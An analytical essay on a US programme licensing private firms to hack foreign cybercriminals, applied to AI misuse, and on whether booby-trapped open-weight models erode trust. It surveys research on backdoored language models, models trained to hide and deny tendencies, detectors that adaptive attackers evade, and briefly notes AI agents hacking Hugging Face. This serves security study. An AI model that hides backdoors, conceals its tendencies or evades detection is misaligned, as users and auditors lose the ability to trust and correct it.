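Two directors, one from each department, run the programme. Before the company carries out any operation, they must review it, consult each other and approve it in writing. The company then works on the government's behalf and under its supervision. This is much stricter than the 2017 bill, under which a defender needed only an acknowledgement from the FBI.

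The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. It is unclear from the public text whether a more senior official could approve one. If a company believes that an approved operation may have such a result, it must tell the Center immediately.

A company must also stop if it discovers that its activity has gone beyond what the directors approved. The memorandum gives the examples of accidentally targeting a US person, a computer in the United States or a computer that a US person controls. The company must then alert the Center, which informs the Justice Department. It must also carry out "minimization procedures", which normally restrict keeping and sharing information about Americans.

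Foreign bystanders have less protection. If the hijacked hospital computer were in Munich, the company would have to stop only if hitting it went beyond the approved plan. The programme must respect US international obligations, but the published rules don't require anyone to tell the hospital what happened, and the memorandum gives the hospital no new right to sue.

The two departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, as a bond or in escrow, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. That could be a serious penalty for a small firm but would be a minor one for a large firm. The memorandum does not reserve the money for people the company harms.

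#### Where the programme stands

Officials had 60 days, until 11 October, to agree on operating procedures. The Straits Times' *US takes risky bet on private ‘pirates’ to combat cybercrime* (2026) reported that some details would stay classified. In late September, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, defended the programme, saying it would benefit all Americans (Geller, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*, 2026).

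Four days after the deadline for the procedures, the administration was still working to fill the programme's leadership posts. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that the administration had not settled how companies would be paid or what protections they would have. These are basic contract terms, so the programme was probably not ready for regular use in mid-October.

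No participating company or completed operation appears to have been publicly identified by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because companies must report their activities to the government but nobody has to tell the public. In *[FORECAST] Who Gets to Hack Back for the Government?*, a security company's blog post from September, Wes (2026) put the chance of public confirmation within a year at 45%, counting either a named participant or an operation that the government attributed to the programme. The directors are due to send their first report in February 2027 to two White House officials, who don't have to publish it.

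### Four cases of AI misuse

The programme can target any foreign group that commits "cyber-enabled crime" against the US government, a US person or US interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one. American companies generally count as US persons, as do citizens and permanent residents. The memorandum doesn't define cyber-enabled crime and never mentions AI, so whether a group can be targeted depends more on what it does to its victims than on which software it uses.

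| Target | Is it a foreign group? | Does it commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake-extortion ring abroad | Yes | Yes, if any victims are American | Covered |
| Foreign reseller of stolen AI access | Yes, unless one person runs it alone | Yes, if it steals from American customers | Probably covered |
| US hobbyist altering an open model | No | Usually no crime at all | Not covered |
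| Foreign gang on rented US servers | Yes | Yes, if any victims are American | The gang is covered, but entering the servers may need a court's permission |

#### The extortion ring

Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) lists sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) among common cyber-enabled crimes. A ring that blackmails Americans this way easily fits the definition, but one that targets only people in South Korea probably doesn't. Neither does a man who works alone, because the definition requires a group.

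A foreign site that publishes sexual deepfakes without blackmailing anyone might also qualify. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 made it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to knowingly publish such images of an identifiable person without consent. But if the victims are American and the site's owner is a single person abroad, the programme still wouldn't apply.

Destroying an extortion ring's server would not destroy copies of the images that its members keep elsewhere. The members might also publish the images in revenge, or because they no longer expect to be paid. Security leaders whom Bloomberg Government interviewed about private hacking in general warned that it could lead to "revictimization". Secretly monitoring the ring to identify its members for the police would therefore often be safer for the victims than attacking the server, although it would still involve a break-in.

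#### The reseller of stolen access

Storm-2139, the network that Microsoft sued, is a possible example of this case. It allegedly stole from American companies, and some of its members seem to have been abroad and others in the United States. The memorandum has no rule for when a mixed group counts as foreign. An operation against the members in the United States would first need whatever authorisation US law requires, such as a warrant.

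There was also less need for a break-in, since replacing the stolen keys had already ended their misuse.

AI companies might try to stretch the definition of cyber-enabled crime to cover large-scale distillation, such as the copying through fraudulent accounts that Anthropic alleges against three Chinese laboratories. They could point out that fraud and economic espionage are both on Baker McKenzie's list. Officials would have good reason to refuse. Part of the complaint concerns terms of service, which are a contract matter, and breaking into a prominent Chinese laboratory could cause a diplomatic crisis over something that account checks and lawsuits might handle.

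#### The hobbyist

An American hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model is neither foreign nor a group, and changing the weights is usually lawful. Using the model to make sexual images of children would be a serious crime, but the police would investigate it in the ordinary way. If a foreign gang later used the hobbyist's model, the gang's crimes wouldn't make the hobbyist a foreign group, and attacking the hobbyist's computer wouldn't affect the gang's copy.

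Targeting foreign gangs excludes much of the misuse on deepfake forums, where people share open models. Even a successful campaign would not affect forum users who work alone.

#### The rented servers

The definition depends on who belongs to the group, not on where its computers are. A foreign gang that rents servers in Virginia still counts as foreign, but the servers usually belong to an American hosting company. Entering them deliberately would require any authorisation US law requires, possibly including a judge's. If a participating company learned only after getting in that the servers were in the US, it would have to stop.

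Renting American servers would therefore give a gang some protection from the programme, but little overall. A US court can order the hosting company to disconnect the machines and preserve the evidence on them, without anyone hacking into them.

### The argument over speed and mistakes

CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* makes a fairly strong case for involving companies. It cites estimates that cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year. Some large companies run vast networks and have intelligence on criminals that rivals a government's, while officials already have more work than they can handle. Companies could help act faster and on a larger scale against ransomware gangs and scam compounds in Asia, and many want to.

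The approval process could cancel much of the gain in speed. Officials must check each proposal against the plans of other federal bodies, including the military and the intelligence agencies, so that a company doesn't disrupt an operation already under way. CSIS warns that working out whether a group is criminal or state-run could take months, and that the chance to act might pass in the meantime. A small deepfake service could move to another host well before then.

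The memorandum partly avoids this delay by assuming that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. It excludes only groups that are part of a government or wholly under its control, so a group that a government pays, protects or sometimes directs could still be a target. CSIS reads the exclusion more broadly, as forbidding action against state-associated groups. DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump’s new offensive cyber program*, points out that criminal hackers in Russia are hard to distinguish from the government. The assumption of independence therefore also makes it more likely that a company will attack people whom a foreign government wants to protect.

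#### Hitting the wrong computer

Attackers work through hijacked machines and may also plant clues that point to someone else. In *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026) accept that investigators have become much better at identifying attackers, but list mistaken identity among the main risks for companies.

Scale makes these mistakes harder to avoid. Suppose a company has correctly identified each server in an operation with a probability of 95%, and the operation disables 40 servers. If the errors are independent, the chance of disabling at least one wrong server is

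$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

On average, two of the 40 would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and a careful company might do much better on each server. But a programme that carries out many more operations will also make more mistakes, unless its accuracy improves as it grows.

Officials who approve a written proposal can catch only the errors visible in it. If the company's evidence points to the wrong machine, the directors may have no independent way to tell. They could ask a second company to check the identification before they approve any destructive operation. This would take longer, but the delay would do little harm compared with disabling a hospital.

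#### Retaliation

Criminals can retaliate against a company's staff as well as its computers. CSIS reports that companies are particularly worried about cartels, which the administration counts as transnational criminal organisations. CSIS recommends that the Justice Department and the FBI make plans to protect employees.

Businesses that never joined the programme could also suffer. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that US operations could escalate joint campaigns by foreign governments and criminals. A small company with weak security might be an easier target for revenge than the firm that carried out the operation. Nobody knows how often this would happen, since criminals already attack American businesses for money and an outsider might not be able to tell revenge from an ordinary attack.

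#### Prosecution abroad and civil suits

A US official's approval doesn't make it legal for a company to hack a server in Germany. Cooper and colleagues name British, German and Chinese hacking laws that a company could violate, and a company with staff or offices in those countries has more to lose. The company might not know which country's law applies until it finds out where the server is.

Foreign courts may not accept a contractor's defence that it was only helping the US government. In 2021, a US federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from NSO Group, an Israeli spyware company. WhatsApp had sued NSO over attacks on its users, and NSO claimed immunity because its customers were foreign governments.

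Companies can't be sure of protection at home either. Cooper and colleagues point out that no court has decided whether the anti-hacking statute's exemption for government agencies covers a private company working for one. Close federal control should help a participating company argue that it is covered, and the memorandum seems designed to provide that control. State hacking laws and ordinary claims for damages would still apply, because a presidential memorandum can't repeal them.

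The government can agree to cover some contractors' losses from "unusually hazardous" work. WilmerHale explains that the rules don't define this phrase and that agencies commonly apply it to activities such as nuclear work, so it is unclear whether it covers hacking. A later president could also end the programme. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted in IANS's *When Companies Become Cyber Combatants* (2026), considers this foreseeable unless the programme is wildly successful, and expects liability to become a problem once the legal authority ends.

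CSIS wants Congress to give participating companies blanket legal protection and review it after a year. The protection would probably attract more companies, but an innocent person whose server they destroyed might then have nobody to sue and have to bear the loss. Congress could avoid this by protecting the companies only if the government compensated the people they harmed, including foreigners.

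#### Whether attack is the best use of the money

Critics also doubt that more operations would have much lasting effect, since criminal groups have often recovered from police takedowns. Cooper and colleagues add that the administration obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while cutting about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. These figures don't show that the cuts funded the operations. But defence can reach further than attack, since replacing a leaked key makes it useless to every thief, while attacking one reseller leaves the others in business.

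CSIS suggests beginning with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency. Officials could measure the result by counting the money recovered and the wallets seized by mistake. A pilot against deepfake extortion would need different measures, such as the number of new victims and whether the gang resumed under another name. It would also need a comparison with similar gangs that nobody attacked, because a fall in reports might have some other cause.

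### Australia and Japan

Australia and Japan have assigned public agencies to disrupt attackers instead of licensing companies to do it. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, has a legal duty to disrupt cybercrime by people outside Australia. After criminals stole the records of millions of customers from the health insurer Medibank in 2022, the government assigned about 100 staff from the Directorate and the federal police to a standing operation against such groups.

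Australian police can also disrupt crime inside the country. Under a 2021 law, they can apply for a data disruption warrant, which lets them secretly add, copy, change or delete data to frustrate a serious offence. A judge or a member of a federal tribunal must normally approve it. The offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. Since 2024, sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent has carried up to six years, so police could seek a warrant against someone in Sydney who was sharing such images. The US programme could not be used against a person doing the same in Chicago.

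Japan passed its "active cyber defence" legislation in May 2025. It allows specially designated police officers, and in some serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, to enter and disable a server that attackers are using, if serious harm would otherwise be likely. They normally need an independent oversight body's approval first, but in an emergency they can inform it afterwards. The police must consult the foreign minister before acting against a server abroad.

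The Japanese test depends more on the danger from the server than on who controls it, so officials can respond without first deciding whether the attacker is a criminal or a spy. That avoids the months of work CSIS fears. But the power is for stopping attacks on computer systems, so it probably doesn't extend to a site that makes deepfakes from photographs its customers upload.

Using public employees doesn't solve the problem of attribution, and Germany might object just as strongly to a Japanese officer breaking into a server in Munich as to an American contractor. But it removes the profit motive from the choice of target and makes a government directly responsible for mistakes, so the hospital knows whom to ask for compensation if it learns who broke in.

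## Whether these tactics weaken trust in open models

Someone who downloads a faulty model often doesn't know who is responsible or whether the fault was deliberate. If well-meaning people start hiding traps in weights, these doubts could drive users away from open models altogether.

### Four kinds of trust

Suppose a developer at a small clinic wants an open-weight model to summarise medical notes. Using one involves trust in four things:

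- **The file:** this download is what its page describes, with no malicious code or hidden behaviour.
- **The publisher:** whoever released the model was honest and competent, so their next model will probably be sound too.
- **The repository:** a site such as Hugging Face keeps intruders out, scans uploads and enforces its own rules.
- **Openness as a policy:** releasing weights is a good idea in general. This matters most to the lawmakers and employers who decide whether the clinic may use such models.

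A person can lose one kind of trust and keep the others. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. People who download one probably get what the tag describes, so they have no reason to distrust the file. A lawmaker might still see the collection as an argument against open release. The article also mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026 and that Nvidia is buying the company. Either event could affect trust in the repository, though neither involves booby-trapped weights.

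The damage to trust from a secret trap would depend on who set it. Users can avoid an anonymous account that uploads a trapped model, but if a well-known company were caught doing the same, users would have reason to doubt all its other models.

The argument that sabotage weakens trust has four steps:

1. Users can't fully inspect a model's weights.
2. Well-meant sabotage adds to the number of harmful files.
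3. Users can't tell a well-meant trap from a malicious one.
4. They therefore give up open models, or use only those from a few large publishers.

### How well anyone can inspect weights

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between hiding malicious code in a model's file, so that it runs when a user loads the model, and training a backdoor into the weights. Ordinary malware scanners look for malicious code, so they don't detect a learned backdoor, which consists only of numbers, like the rest of the weights.

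Microsoft built a scanner that can detect learned backdoors without being given the trigger. It relies on three signs: a trigger draws an unusual amount of the model's attention, a backdoored model tends to repeat pieces of the data that planted the backdoor, and incomplete versions of the trigger often work too. The company tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the best scanner of this kind found 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms.

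A scanner that wrongly flags none of n clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, so it would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%. Microsoft says that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in varying ways.

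In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked one of their own backdoored models for leaked training data and found only weak signs of it. They instead propose training a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored between 0.40 and 0.91 on four backdoored models from other researchers, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The 518 groups included a few close to the triggers, which an auditor who didn't know what to look for might leave out.

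#### Reading the weights without running the model

Some detectors examine only the weights, so checking thousands of files takes less computation. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests one on adapters, small files that change how a larger model behaves. The detector reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, and it separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100% accuracy for three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the researchers first had to train it on hundreds of adapters they had labelled as clean or poisoned. Khilar cites another study in which detection from weights fell from a perfect score at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

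Khilar's own method, which needs no poisoned examples, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. Khilar then took the role of an attacker who knew the method and trained models to evade it. The method found the trigger in none of these eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. These methods may therefore catch careless saboteurs but miss those who adapt to avoid detection.

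*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that the US intelligence community began in 2020. It reports that analysing a model's weights to find backdoors works much less well on large, complex models. Searching for the trigger worked better but took far more computing power. Even after finding a backdoor, nobody could be sure of removing all of it.

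#### Hidden behaviour without a trigger phrase

A model can also have a hidden tendency, such as flattering its users or favouring one country, that needs no special phrase to trigger it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have such tendencies and to deny them. They then had an AI agent question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden tendency. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool generated a wide variety of prompts and didn't need access to the weights, while the tools that examined the models' internals did worse. The agent was a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more.

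#### A mathematical limit

Better detectors can't solve the problem for every kind of network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that in one class of networks, a trainer can plant a backdoor that nobody can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. The proof limits the statistical distance ε between honest and backdoored networks. Someone who receives one or the other with equal probability can guess which it is with a success rate of at most

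$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

If ε is 0.02, the best possible detector is right 51% of the time. The proof requires the model's first layer to be fixed random numbers. Today's language models don't have such a layer, so backdoors in them may be easier to find.

The claim that users can't fully inspect weights is therefore correct, but it gives them little reason to switch to closed models, which they can inspect even less. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model's files. Users can also limit the damage without inspecting the model. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, a model on a computer with no network access can't send data to anyone, whatever its weights contain. This would protect the privacy of the clinic's patients, but not the accuracy of its summaries.

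### How many harmful files there are

Counts of dangerous files on Hugging Face vary enormously. The security company Protect AI reports in *4M Models Scanned* that by April 2025 it had scanned 1.41 million repositories (each one project's page and files) and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models had its own repository, about 3.7% of the scanned repositories were affected. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five malicious models, or about one per 650,000 repositories.

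The counts differ mainly because Protect AI flags anything that could run unexpected code, whatever its author intended, while Düzgün counted files with actual malware. The five models Düzgün found were also all in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, so any malware in other formats would add to the total. People or programs had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but a download doesn't necessarily mean an infection.

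Another popular format, pickle, is riskier by design because a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading the model. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "unsafe" label may itself overstate the danger, since the researchers ran three scanners on files with that label and counted every alarm as false.

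These scans all look for dangerous code, so they don't show how many models have learned backdoors. They also don't sort files by motive. The fake AI tools that NullBulge put on Hugging Face were probably meant to make money, and self-destructing models such as SEAM come from researchers who work openly. Well-meant sabotage therefore seems to have added very few harmful files so far. But confirmed malware is so rare that a handful of activists could raise the total substantially, since five more trapped models would double Düzgün's count.

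#### What an alarm tells the user

When harmful files are rare, most alarms are false even if the scanner is good. Suppose one file in 10,000 is bad, and a scanner catches every bad file but also flags 1% of the good ones. Among a million files, 100 are bad and 999,900 are good. The scanner flags all 100 bad files and 9,999 good ones, so the chance that a flagged file is bad is

$$\frac{100}{100+9{,}999}\approx 1\%$$

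The table repeats the calculation with other false-alarm rates. The highest comes from Qin and colleagues, who found that PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. They reported a rate of 0.7% for their own scanner, DITTO.

| False-alarm rate | Good files flagged | Share of flagged files that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1% (PickleScan) | 250,975 | 0.04% |
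| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.7% (DITTO) | 6,999 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

If saboteurs doubled the number of bad files, the share in the 1% case would rise only to about 2%. A user who investigated every alarm would hardly notice the difference. Thousands of honest publishers would have a warning on their models, and users would learn to ignore warnings. Poor scanners may therefore do more than sabotage to weaken trust in individual files, at least while sabotage is rare.

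A file that passes the scan is very likely safe, but mainly because bad files are rare to begin with. If the scanner missed 12 of the 100 bad files, about one in 82,000 of the files it passed would be bad.

### Whether the motive matters

The clinic loses its patients' data whether the person who trapped the model hates AI or wants to sell the records. Motive therefore matters little to someone deciding whether to open a file, so it is sensible for Protect AI to ignore it.

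Motive matters more when a user decides whether to trust the publisher again, but it can be very hard to establish. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses without anyone planting them. For instance, a model trained mainly on images of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An odd trigger discovered by an auditor may therefore have been planted deliberately or have arisen by accident during training.

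But users can lose trust even when they know the motive. The node-ipc package was protestware, which is software that its maintainer alters as a protest, and everyone could see who had sabotaged it and why. The maintainer defended the module as "public, documented, licensed and open source", according to *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* (2023), but many users were angry anyway. The argument about trust therefore doesn't need its third step, because a user may leave after learning that the publisher is willing to sabotage anyone at all.

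### What developers do after a scare

Some reactions to node-ipc closely match the argument's conclusion. *Ethical Considerations Towards Protestware* quotes one user who wrote that trust in open source, which had rested on developers' goodwill, was "practically gone". Another comment predicted that a few "corporate giants" would benefit. These remarks come from a heated discussion and don't show what software the commenters went on to install.

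Opinion was more divided about colors.js, a package with more than 3.3 billion lifetime downloads and over 19,000 dependent projects. Its maintainer sabotaged it to protest large companies using free software without supporting the people who write it. *Developer Reactions to Protestware in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a diverse response, including a debate about whether the sabotage was justified. A maintainer who wants payment may get more sympathy than one who deletes strangers' files, so reactions to a trapped model could depend heavily on what the trap does.

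Download figures suggest that many people keep using files despite warnings. In the data from Qin and colleagues, the most popular model labeled "unsafe" had about 600,000 downloads a month, and the most popular labeled "caution", from Nvidia, had 1.5 million. Users may trust these publishers more than the scanner, and given its false-alarm rates they may be right. However, automated systems make many downloads without anyone reading the label. The data also cover only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, so they leave out any model that users had abandoned.

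Hugging Face has also kept growing. Düzgün's count of public repositories in November 2026 was more than twice the number Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. This growth shows that people are still willing to publish models there, but it doesn't show how carefully users choose among them.

#### Chinese models

Security worries about Chinese open models could reveal more about how users respond to suspicion, but only if researchers distinguish between different kinds of findings. Haselhorst and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 for political censorship, and their method ranked the relevant prompts much better than chance (0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order). Users may reasonably dislike hidden censorship, but it isn't evidence that the model steals data or sabotages code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns against treating a model's national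 origin as evidence of a backdoor. It adds that a backdoor planted by researchers doesn't show that the original developer planted one.

Open weights also make such suspicions easier to investigate. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the leading ones. A security finding might therefore lower trust in one publisher while strengthening the case for openness.

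#### Data that would measure the effect

None of this evidence measures whether sabotage drives people away from open models. A repository could help by publishing each model's weekly downloads before and after a security finding, with automated downloads counted separately. Researchers would need to compare the affected model with similar ones, because a fall in downloads may only mean that a better model has come out. Users switch to new models quickly. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

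If users were switching to well-known publishers, the share of downloads going to the ten largest would rise. That share could also rise because large publishers' models are better, so a survey would have to ask developers why they switched and whether their employers had restricted the choice. An experiment could test the effect of traps more directly by offering developers the same model with no safeguard, with a documented one, or with a news report that its publisher had hidden a trap in an earlier release.

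### Safeguards that developers announce

Some safeguards could make open release easier to justify. Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should release the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They found no common standard for making that decision, and no way for outsiders to verify that companies follow their own safety policies. A developer who publishes a tamper-resistant model along with its tests and results would supply some of the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues similarly want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

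In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models may move risks elsewhere without reducing them. Countries without large data centres depend on models that others have trained. If these countries lose access, some users will turn to informal channels or to foreign services with less oversight. Closed models can be tampered with too. Gomes cites a study in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards through a commercial fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Gomes would rather make openness safer through safeguards that outsiders can verify, especially ones built into computer chips.

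This argument depends on the safeguards working. TAR and SEAM both failed against simple attacks, so a regulator would be wrong to approve a dangerous model because it had one of them. A developer who exaggerates a safeguard could also damage trust in open release when someone breaks it. The documentation should therefore include the successful attacks and the drawbacks for ordinary users, preferably as measured by people outside the company.

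A regulator can't give a developer credit for a secret trap, because nobody outside the company has tested it. Secrecy also leaves honest users unprepared. With documentation, a clinic could check in advance whether its fine-tuning might ruin a self-destructing model.

Announcing a safeguard in an open-weight model also helps attackers, but I think the benefits usually outweigh this because attackers can study the weights for as long as they like anyway.

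The warning also has to reach people who download a modified copy. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several countries. If someone fine-tunes a self-destructing model on harmless data and uploads the result without the original documentation, the next user may not know that it can self-destruct. Repositories could reduce this problem by requiring uploaders to name the model they started from and displaying its warnings automatically.

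Some hidden properties could increase trust. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a backdoor of the kind they studied can prove who trained a network, because only the trainer can produce the secret that unlocks it. Microsoft says developers already plant triggers in language models as fingerprints, which its scanner may miss. If developers declared that a model contained a fingerprint, without revealing the trigger, an auditor who found something suspicious could ask them whether the fingerprint explained it.
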